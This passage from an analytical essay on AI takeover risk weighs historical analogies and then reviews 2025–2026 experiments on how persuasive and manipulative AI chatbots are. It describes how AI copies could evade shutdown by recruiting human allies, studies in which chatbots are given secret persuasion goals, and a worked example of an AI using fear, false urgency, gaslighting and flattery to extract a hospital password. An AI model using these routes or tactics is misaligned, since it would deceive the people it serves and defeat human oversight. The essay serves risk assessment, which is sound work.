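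Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with only a modest lead in technology and cunning, even if it starts out knowing little about the place and quarrels within itself. He thinks weapons alone do not explain these victories, because if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left, they would probably not have taken over Mexico. He guesses that the missing factor was experience, since Pizarro could copy Cortés and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for more than a century. Superior intelligence might give an AI a similar advantage. Kokotajlo imagines a war between two groups of people, rather than between people and robots, in which the group with AI advisers wins and then finds that its advisers are in charge.

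The figures support this emphasis on diplomacy. Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army on Cortés's side in the final assault on Tenochtitlán. His five hundred men got tens of thousands of other people to do most of the fighting, which is the kind of power that premise 2 says a bodiless AI could have. But the Spaniards relied on an existing quarrel, since the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for wanting the Aztecs gone.

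Critics of Kokotajlo's essay thought he had left out the main cause, which was disease. Matthew Barnett argued that when a society loses most of its people, its chain of command collapses and it can no longer act together as a smaller society would. Kokotajlo answered that even a 90% loss of strength would only turn odds of 10,000 to one into odds of 1,000 to one, which should still be hopeless for the invaders. Smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and Afonso had no help from disease. For a while Kokotajlo added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he withdrew it after reading what he calls "three giant history books".

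The dispute is over whether a society's power shrinks in proportion to its population or much faster. Barnett's view seems more plausible for a sudden epidemic that nobody understands. But it weakens the comparison less than he supposed, because civil wars and other upheavals are common enough that someone looking for an opportunity could wait for one.

Luck is harder to rule out. Kokotajlo thinks that three such conquests, by men from one corner of Europe within a few decades, cannot be a coincidence, and he denies that the conquistadors had many failures. But they did have some notable ones. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had come to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men to conquer it, and four of them came back. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513.

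Another difference is that the conquistadors could fight, and an AI could not. Without swords and horses, Cortés might never have got an audience or allies. The Aztecs also had no chance to study him beforehand, whereas developers can test an AI model for months and retrain it if they dislike what they find. But a language model has an advantage in knowledge, since it has been trained on more writing about human beings than any person could read, while Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed.

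### Strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems could take over even if they were only about as capable as people, because there could be too many of them. He makes this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes.

His calculation uses a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need. Suppose that around 2036 a developer trains a model that can do anything a person can do while working remotely. Training it takes 10^30 calculations, and running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computing power that went into training could then run the model for

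10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years

or, in other words, run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 1,000 times the number of people who work for Google, over 100 times the American armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could do research on how to run still more copies on the same machines. Karnofsky thinks the number could soon reach billions.

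The number of copies depends on the ratio between the compute used to train a model and the compute needed to run it, both of which are uncertain. Karnofsky's figure for running a model is about a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the report's figure instead, and changing nothing else, reduces the number of copies to about 32 million. If training a human-level model needs only 10^27 calculations, and running it still takes 10^14 per second, there would be only about 317,000 copies, or the population of a medium-sized city. Lower training requirements therefore make human-level AI arrive sooner but in smaller numbers. Karnofsky notes that the report's central assumptions, taken together, would give more copies than his own. A developer may also own many more computers than it used for one training run.

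The calculation matters little unless the copies work together against people. Karnofsky assumes this for the sake of argument and leaves the question of motive for later. He argues that millions of copies working remotely could threaten people even though people can switch off computers, because AI systems would by then be running throughout the economy and could get hold of property and servers safe from shutdown, for instance by recruiting human allies. He also argues that we would be worried if a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, even though they couldn't physically touch us.

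Some people hope that well-behaved AI systems would keep the others in check. Karnofsky replies that this "balance of power" is no help if the AI systems side with one another. He is right, but it is uncertain whether they would. His answer about the off switch also implies that the copies need influence as well as numbers, since they aren't safe from shutdown until they have deceived or won over the people who could shut them down.

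Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, drew a similar picture in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, and that they get through ten mental steps for every one that anyone else takes. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A competent security official, he thinks, might describe it to a head of state as the most serious threat in a century, "possibly ever". (Fortune (2026) remarked that he did not say which threat of a century ago he had in mind.)

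Amodei uses the figure of 50 million as an illustration, not a forecast. In more technical terms, he describes "millions of instances" running on the computers he expects to exist by about 2027, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He answers the objection that the geniuses would have no bodies by arguing that they could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, and that people already do many things for others they have never met, such as delivering parcels.

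Unlike a real country, which has land, farms and an army, a data centre stands in somebody else's country and buys its electricity from somebody else's power stations. Amodei's geniuses are more like 50 million foreign experts living in one compound, which the host government can surround. As copies of a few models, they would also share blind spots. Amodei himself says the comparison is imperfect because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something quite alien, and that the key question is whether they would choose to take over.

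### Humans among other species

Introductions to the subject often begin with the fact that people dominate animals stronger than themselves. The argument is that people owe this to their intelligence, so something more intelligent would dominate people.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, rejects the first half of this argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might spend all day getting a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from knowledge that other people collected and from a society that coordinates millions of strangers. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace estimates that anyone who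 expects an AI somewhat cleverer than a person to outdo a whole society is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

This is a strong objection to the idea of a single, isolated AI genius. It is much weaker against Karnofsky and Amodei, who both describe AI on the scale of a society. Grace accepts that AI systems can probably draw on humanity's written knowledge, and coordinate with one another, better than people can. She also argues that a person's power depends on what society lets them do, and that people could refuse to give AI systems legal rights, wages or positions of authority. They could do so, but a good deal of authority is already passing to AI without any change in the law. OpenAI's researchers, for example, give their agents work that would take a person several hours.

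Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, reverses the comparison in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He supposes that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and tells the story through the humans' memoirs.

In the first memoir, people build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they never study anything else, so they are helpless when a disease wipes out colonies. In the second, people get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms and release them next to the colonies to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain to them what an anteater farm is. In later memoirs, people may only take actions that ants would recognise, so they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but are not allowed to develop a fungicide. In the last memoir, a council debates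 what ants would think of travelling at close to the speed of light if they could think about it.

The memoirs are meant to show that a much less intelligent party may be unable to give sensible instructions even to a servant that wants to obey. If that is right, people could lose control of events without anyone seizing it from them. Conitzer admits that the comparison is "very much broken" in some respects, since people and ants both evolved, while people are building AI. He also doubts that the gap in intelligence will be this wide in every case that matters. He finds it more realistic, at least in the nearer term, that AI will become vastly superior in some respects and remain inferior in others, and he thinks this could be disastrous enough.

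The examples of ants and anteaters do little to support premise 2 as it applies to a system without a body. People destroy ants' nests by physical means, such as boots, boiling water and poison, rather than by persuasion.

### Hawking's cat and the Australian emus

The same difficulty underlies the best-known counterexamples, which the web developer Maciej Cegłowski presented in a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). Suppose Stephen Hawking, who could barely move, wants his cat to get into its carrier. He is far more intelligent than the cat and may know a lot about cats, but if it doesn't want to go in, he can do nothing. Einstein could pick his cat up, but he would be using his arms rather than his intellect, and the cat would fight hard. In the last example, Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to massacre emus in the 1930s, but the birds scattered and the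 army gave up.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published a reply, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The reply argues that an AI that wanted a cat in a carrier could hire someone online to put it there, as Hawking could have. It also argues that people are much easier to influence with words than cats are, because people act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, and that an AI could persuade, employ or blackmail them over the telephone.

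This answer seems right. Hawking's intelligence did not help him because he had no way to use it to influence the cat, whereas an AI can influence a person through language. Cegłowski also suggested that an AI far more intelligent than us might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. That was a reasonable guess in 2016, but it is less convincing now that developers train AI on vast quantities of human writing. We have no comparable material from cats. His argument still applies to people who will not listen, since they are as safe from persuasion as the cat.

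In discussing the emus, MIRI argues that repeated encounters favour the more adaptable side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. The emus' later history supports this. After soldiers with machine guns failed, the government relied on paying a bounty for each bird to hunters, who claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. The bounties' success weakens the Emu War as evidence against premise 2.

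But MIRI's reply assumes that the cleverer side gets another try. The emus could not disband the Australian army after its first defeat, whereas people who catch an AI system in a failed attempt can switch it off or retrain it, and warn everyone else who runs a similar system. The emu example doesn't show whether the AI or its overseers would learn more from each failure.

### Corporations and states

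Large human institutions are a more serious counterexample, and they already run most of the world. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (November 2025) quotes a talk by Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, who said, "Superintelligence is already all around us: corporations, democracies, religions, cultures". Such institutions can do things that no individual can. Weyl thinks they work because the people inside them keep supplying feedback. In Japanese car factories after the Second World War, for instance, workers who received well-chosen information about the whole production process found ways to improve their own part of it.

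No company meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because even the best-run firm is no quicker or wittier in conversation than its cleverest employee. But companies show that people can live with agents far more powerful than themselves and partly control them through laws, markets and courts. Grace has cited companies' record as a reason to doubt the case for AI risk.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to her, objects that states are a fairer comparison than companies, because the most powerful AI systems are the ones to worry about and the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. This comparison is also less comforting, since in the twentieth century governments started two world wars, starved millions of their own citizens and built enough nuclear weapons to destroy most cities on Earth. People have learned to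 restrain some governments, mostly through elections, courts and other governments, but it took centuries and many of the attempts failed.

Perhaps the most important difference between corporations and AI is that corporations consist of people, who can usually stop their employer from doing anything too objectionable. A reader made this point in a comment on the forum version of Grace's essay, *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, adding that large companies find it very hard to run a conspiracy without a leak, whereas an AI would have no trouble coordinating with itself. The claim about AI is too confident, since a developer can set some copies to watch the others. But some of the soldiers and clerks a tyrant needs will refuse orders, while copies of a model with a common fault might all obey. Weyl himself warned that digital systems become dangerous when their designers separate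 them from people and so from people's feedback. Companies that replace employees with AI also lose people who might have objected.

### Possibility and likelihood

*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* finds that policymakers and the public use a "dazzling range" of comparisons for AI, and argues that these can strongly affect how the world responds to it. For example, someone who thinks of AI as a tiger cub will probably want to confine it rather than audit it like a corporation.

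Comparisons can show that small size does not make an agent safe. One counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that nothing so small could be dangerous. The Covid virus is a counterexample with no intelligence, and Cortés led a small group that won by getting other people to fight for them. Anyone who relies on the program being confined to a box needs a better reason to think it is safe, such as a rule that the people around the box will actually keep.

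These comparisons cannot show how likely AI is to take control. Estimating that would require counting failures as well as successes, and failures are easily forgotten. Most viruses never infect humans, and few people have heard of failed conquistadors such as Narváez. Even a complete count would only give the success rate of viruses or conquistadors, and nobody knows how to convert either rate into a probability for AI. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% may be a sensible guess, but the tiger cub comparison is not evidence for it. Better evidence has to come from AI systems and the people they try to influence.

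## Experiments comparing AI with human persuaders

Premise 3 is that influence can move people far enough that they lose control of events. Researchers have measured how far an AI can shift a stranger's opinion by arguing in a text chat much better than they have measured any other part of this premise. Shifting an opinion is far from taking control, but premise 3 would be doubtful if AI turned out to be a poor persuader even in these chats.

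In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader, while a control group chats about something unrelated. If average agreement rises from 45 to 58 among those who chatted with the persuader and from 45 to 46 in the control group, the effect is 12 points, because one point of the rise would have happened anyway. An average of 12 could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people changed sides.

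Until recently, experiments found AI and people about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found an overall difference of only 0.02 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, had a win rate of 51.2% in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters.

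### AI against debaters and canvassers

In June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported a harder test of newer models, with four experiments covering 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant discussed one of ten British policy proposals with either an AI model or a human persuader, without knowing which. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, all instructed to argue from facts and evidence. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

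| Human persuaders | Number | Experience and preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | No selection for skill | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Laypeople who came through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | World championship debaters, with about 1.5 hours of practice chats | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A median of about 10,000 career conversations, and a week to study the issues | 5.9 pp |

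The experts had good reason to try, since the prizes included £1,000 bonuses and the canvassers earned £140 an hour. AI still moved people by an average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the human group.

In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on methods such as telling stories or listening well than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

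The statistical analysis also found no measurable difference in persuasiveness among the elite debaters. World championship debaters are unlikely to be equally good, so something about the chat may have limited all of them.

### Coaching and a slower AI

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by coaching 43 of the debaters. They used a tool that let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have said at important moments. Compared with AI conversations from the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after. The table gives 4.6 because it pools AI's results across experiments.

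Slowing the AI down worked better. At full speed, the models sent messages averaging 294 words in less than a second, while the uncoached debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. The researchers made some of the models wait about as long as a debater and write messages of about the same length. Because the models followed word limits only loosely, the researchers reset the limit every day, lowering it after a run of long messages. The slowed AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds. Its effect was 4.2 points smaller than the unrestricted AI's, level with that of the coached debaters.

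At the same speed and length, AI argued about as well as a coached champion, so its lead came from saying more. That lead is still real, because people who use AI to persuade don't have to slow it down. But it may depend on the medium. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, so an AI would lose much of this advantage in a spoken conversation. The chat software also slowed the human persuaders by disabling copy and paste, to keep out AI-written text, and by preventing them from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers might do better.

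### The number of factual claims

The extra words seem to have mattered because they added factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This analysis used a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counted as much as going from 20 to 40. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference in persuasive effect between AI and people was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

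The participants' own ratings fit this account. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their sense of being understood fell by about 7 points.

More claims might persuade more because each one adds a little, or because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims on it, which would be closer to manipulation than to rational persuasion. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

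Accuracy mattered less than quantity, as the number of accurate claims accounted for less of the variation (75%) than the total number of claims. Participants' feeling that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. This is not very surprising, since few people could check 37 claims in 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds.

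An earlier, larger project pointed to the same mechanism. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They compared eight persuasion strategies with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, as did "deep canvassing", a technique campaigners use to draw out people's own experiences.

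The gain in persuasiveness came with a loss of accuracy. Fact-checks rated 81% of all the AI claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

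Newer models may make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion instructions on a subset of the same issues, and its chatbot made 2.0 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the 2025 experiments. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, but the comparison was not controlled.

Not all the evidence supports this account. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave several newer models the same instruction to use facts and found that it did not make them more persuasive overall. It seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations that relied heavily on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Opinions shifted much more in conversations where the AI urged a practical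 step, such as calling a state representative. The causation may be reversed, because an AI may be more likely to suggest a next step to someone who is already changing their mind.

The two findings can both be true. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent sources and numbers were, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims, and a message can make many claims without citing anything. But GPT-5's result shows that more emphasis on facts can backfire. The number of claims explains AI's lead over the debaters well, but it may not explain persuasion in general.

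### Training, model size and personal information

The 2025 experiments also tested what makes one model more persuasive than another. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with a gain of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.

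Hackenburg and colleagues also trained for persuasion directly. They used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the most promising one. This raised the effect of the freely downloadable models they tested by 2.3 points, but added only about 0.6 points to the leading commercial models. A version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Groups that could never afford to train a frontier model can therefore still build persuasive AI.

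The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move people by an average of 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the model's claims would be false.

In the 2025 experiments, tailoring arguments to each person made AI only slightly more persuasive, though many people worry about this use of personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues tried several methods, giving models the participant's initial opinion and reasons and, in some cases, details such as age and political party. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one point.

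Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones, across four studies with 1,788 participants. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, found no benefit from tailoring political messages to demographic details, but they agreed that other methods or better models might produce one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalized appeals raised more money for charity than generic appeals in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than both generic and correctly personalized ones.

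The best-known evidence that personalization makes AI more persuasive has become weaker. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, gender, politics and a few other facts, the odds of the opponent agreeing more after the debate were 81% higher than in debates between two people without such information. This figure compares an informed AI with uninformed people, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the information. For that, the paper compared GPT-4 with and without the information, and reported a significant difference (P = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) changed this to P = 0.07, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The estimated benefit of the information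 is still large, at 49% higher odds, but the margin of error runs from slightly below zero to 128%.

Personal information had only small effects in longer chats, probably because people reveal what they care about as they talk. Once someone has stated their objections, giving the AI their age as well adds little. But none of these experiments gave an AI the kind of information that a personal assistant might collect over years, so such information could still have a larger effect.

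### From opinions to actions

An AI that relied on people to carry out its plans would have to persuade them to act, and agreeing with a statement on a screen commits them to nothing. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured whether participants signed real petitions, on subjects including nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. Signing meant giving a name and email address on the petition's website. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Participants in the first experiment also gave an average of 8 pence more from their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

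How well the AI changed opinions barely predicted how well it prompted action. The correlation between opinion change and signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act gained 21.2 points, and letting the model choose among all the strategies gained 23.7.

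These correlations are less conclusive than they look. With only eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. They also compare strategies rather than individuals, so they do not show that people who change their minds fail to act. But another result supports the distinction between changing opinions and prompting action. Opinions shifted mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. The AI seems to have been good at getting existing supporters to sign.

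The fourth experiment in the contest with human experts applied the petition study's findings. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Claude was told to explain what a donation would achieve. It raised the average gift by 21.3 points, or about 21 pence, over the control condition, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

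This is the best evidence so far that AI can beat professionals at persuading people to give money, but the professionals were working in conditions very different from their usual ones. AppcoUK's donors had given an average of about £36, many times more than anyone could give in the experiment.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, the researchers followed up with participants in the contest with human experts. Of those in the first three experiments, 2,782 rated the same proposals again, a median of ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval, 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI nor the canvassers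 had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

Studies with shorter follow-ups show how quickly effects can fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that a five-minute chat made American Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans, but that most of this effect was gone within a week. These studies used different topics and models, so their figures cannot be combined to estimate a single rate of decline.

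Some of the effect lasted ten months, which is evidence that participants had not simply been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But a single conversation does not permanently reshape someone's views. A persuader would have to keep talking to the same people to change their views for good, but would need to convince them for only a few minutes to get a signature or a payment.

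### Persuasion outside paid experiments

Political campaigns already spend heavily on persuasion, so AI adds a new danger only if it persuades people better than campaigns do. Chen and colleagues compared conversations with four AI models to a 30-to-60-second campaign video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state college fees. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the AI conversations raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the AI models shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement from an earlier study.

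However, the AI models had much more of people's attention. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words, which would take two or three minutes to read, and participants had to reply as well. An advertisement can also reach people who would never choose to discuss immigration with a chatbot.

The greatest weakness of all these experiments is that they paid participants to sit through the argument, so they don't show whether people would choose to do so. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built one with web search and other familiar features, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their views on universal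 basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects came to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

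Part of the reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was small, at 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 for the openly persuasive chatbot. Participants rated the secretly persuasive chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it.

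This result is a reason to lower estimates of what a company could achieve by quietly changing its chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about people who bring up the subject themselves, such as an official asking an AI for advice on a decision. Velez and colleagues also told their chatbot to be discreet and did not train it for persuasion.

People may resist a chatbot more if they know what it is trying to do. Knowing only that it is a machine seems to make little difference, as *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found with Americans in 2024. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that a chatbot persuades less when it discloses that it intends to persuade. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who were strongly warned that the AI was politically biased found it less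 persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations. Such warnings depend on somebody knowing the motive and being willing to disclose it.

The comparison between AI and human experts has other limits. AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, but everyone in the sample had volunteered for online studies, and people who would never do so may respond differently. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and someone deciding how to vote may give more weight to a short message from a friend than to 37 facts from an unknown source. No experienced politicians or negotiators took part. All the conversations were in writing, so the study did not test AI against a person in the same room.

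The stakes were small as well. A participant who gave away the whole £1 bonus was no poorer than before the study, and signing a petition takes a minute. People may be much harder to persuade when they risk losing their savings or their job.

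## Manipulation and the weaknesses it exploits

In most contests with debaters and canvassers, the researchers told the AI to argue from facts and evidence. But an AI could also try to influence people without giving good reasons. Psychologists have long distinguished two ways a message can change someone's mind. In a model that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1986, people weigh the arguments if they care about the subject and have the energy to think. Otherwise, they rely on cues such as how expert the speaker seems. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) notes that opinions people reach by weighing arguments tend to be more stable.

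Manipulation pushes people towards mental shortcuts, such as following a crowd that is running for the exit. Most of these shortcuts are good habits, since the crowd usually has a reason to run. People can't simply give them up, and a manipulator only has to trigger one in a situation where it doesn't apply.

### Seven ways round a person's reasoning

Suppose an AI system is trying to get a password from the night manager of a hospital's computer network, who is not allowed to give it out.

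The AI could start with fear, which fixes people's attention on a threat and makes any way out look attractive. It might tell the manager that hackers are already in the network and that patients will die unless it can lock them out. But fear alone often fails to make people act. In 1965, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students alarming material about tetanus. Only 3% of those who received just this material got vaccinated, compared with 28% of those who also received a map and help planning when to go. A competent manipulator would therefore also offer the manager an easy next step.

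Guilt works because people who think they have done harm want to make up for it, even by helping someone else. In a 1969 experiment by J. Merrill Carlsmith and Alan Gross, students who believed they had given a man electric shocks were much more willing to do an unrelated favour. The AI could remind the manager of a patient who suffered when the records system failed on an earlier shift.

False urgency leaves people no time to check what they are told. The AI might say that a vital repair has to start within four minutes, too soon for the manager to reach a supervisor. Scarcity can also influence people. In 1975, Stephen Worchel and colleagues found that people rated a biscuit as more desirable when it came from a jar of two than from a jar of ten.

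Social pressure can make people go against what they plainly see. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants agreed with the actors about a third of the time, though they almost never made mistakes when alone. An AI trying to get a password from a manager can create the same pressure by writing to the manager under several names. Asch also found that a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity by about three quarters, so a call to one sceptical colleague might be enough to stop the manager from giving the password away.

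People can also come to doubt their own perception or memory, which is the aim of gaslighting. Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell reported in 1995 that about a quarter of their 24 participants fully or partly remembered a childhood incident the researchers had invented. If the manager objects that the rules forbid sharing passwords, the AI could falsely claim that they both agreed on an exception last week. The lie would be especially effective if the manager relied on the AI to keep the notes.

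Flattery makes people like the flatterer and think less critically about what they hear. B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass found in 1997 that praise from a computer pleased people even when they knew it had nothing to do with how well they had done. To persuade a manager to make an exception to a rule, an AI might say that only someone with real judgement would see why the rule doesn't fit the case.

Emotional attachment is slower to build, but people will do things for a friend that they would refuse a stranger. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned users' statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. An AI that had kept the manager company through a year of night shifts could ask for the password as a personal favour.

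Many of these classic experiments were small, and none of them involved anything like a modern AI system.

### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the largest direct test in March 2026. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries, with 10,101 participants (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India). About a third of the participants read information cards that favoured one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which tried to move them towards an option the researchers had picked. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative cues. In the other half, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or make things up.

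The policy questions included whether the police should use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that worked within 20 minutes but left many users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. Participants then decided whether to commit their bonus money to their choice. The funds, the supplements and the campaign groups that asked for donations were fictitious.

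| Outcome | Information cards | Hidden goal | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The switching figures include only people who initially preferred the other option. The differences in donations and supplement trials are small enough to be due to chance.

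Another AI model then checked Gemini's side of the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues: fear, guilt, false urgency, pressure to conform, doubt about one's own perception, false promises, blaming an outside group, and casting doubt on the people and institutions someone relies on, such as the news media. The list did not include flattery or emotional attachment. When the researchers told Gemini to manipulate, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal.

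### Why more cues did not mean more effect

The share of policy responses containing cues more than tripled, but the share of people who switched sides rose only from 46% to 49%, which is not a significant difference. The instruction to manipulate did raise switching between supplements from 41% to 55%, and it led more people to put extra money into a fund they already preferred.

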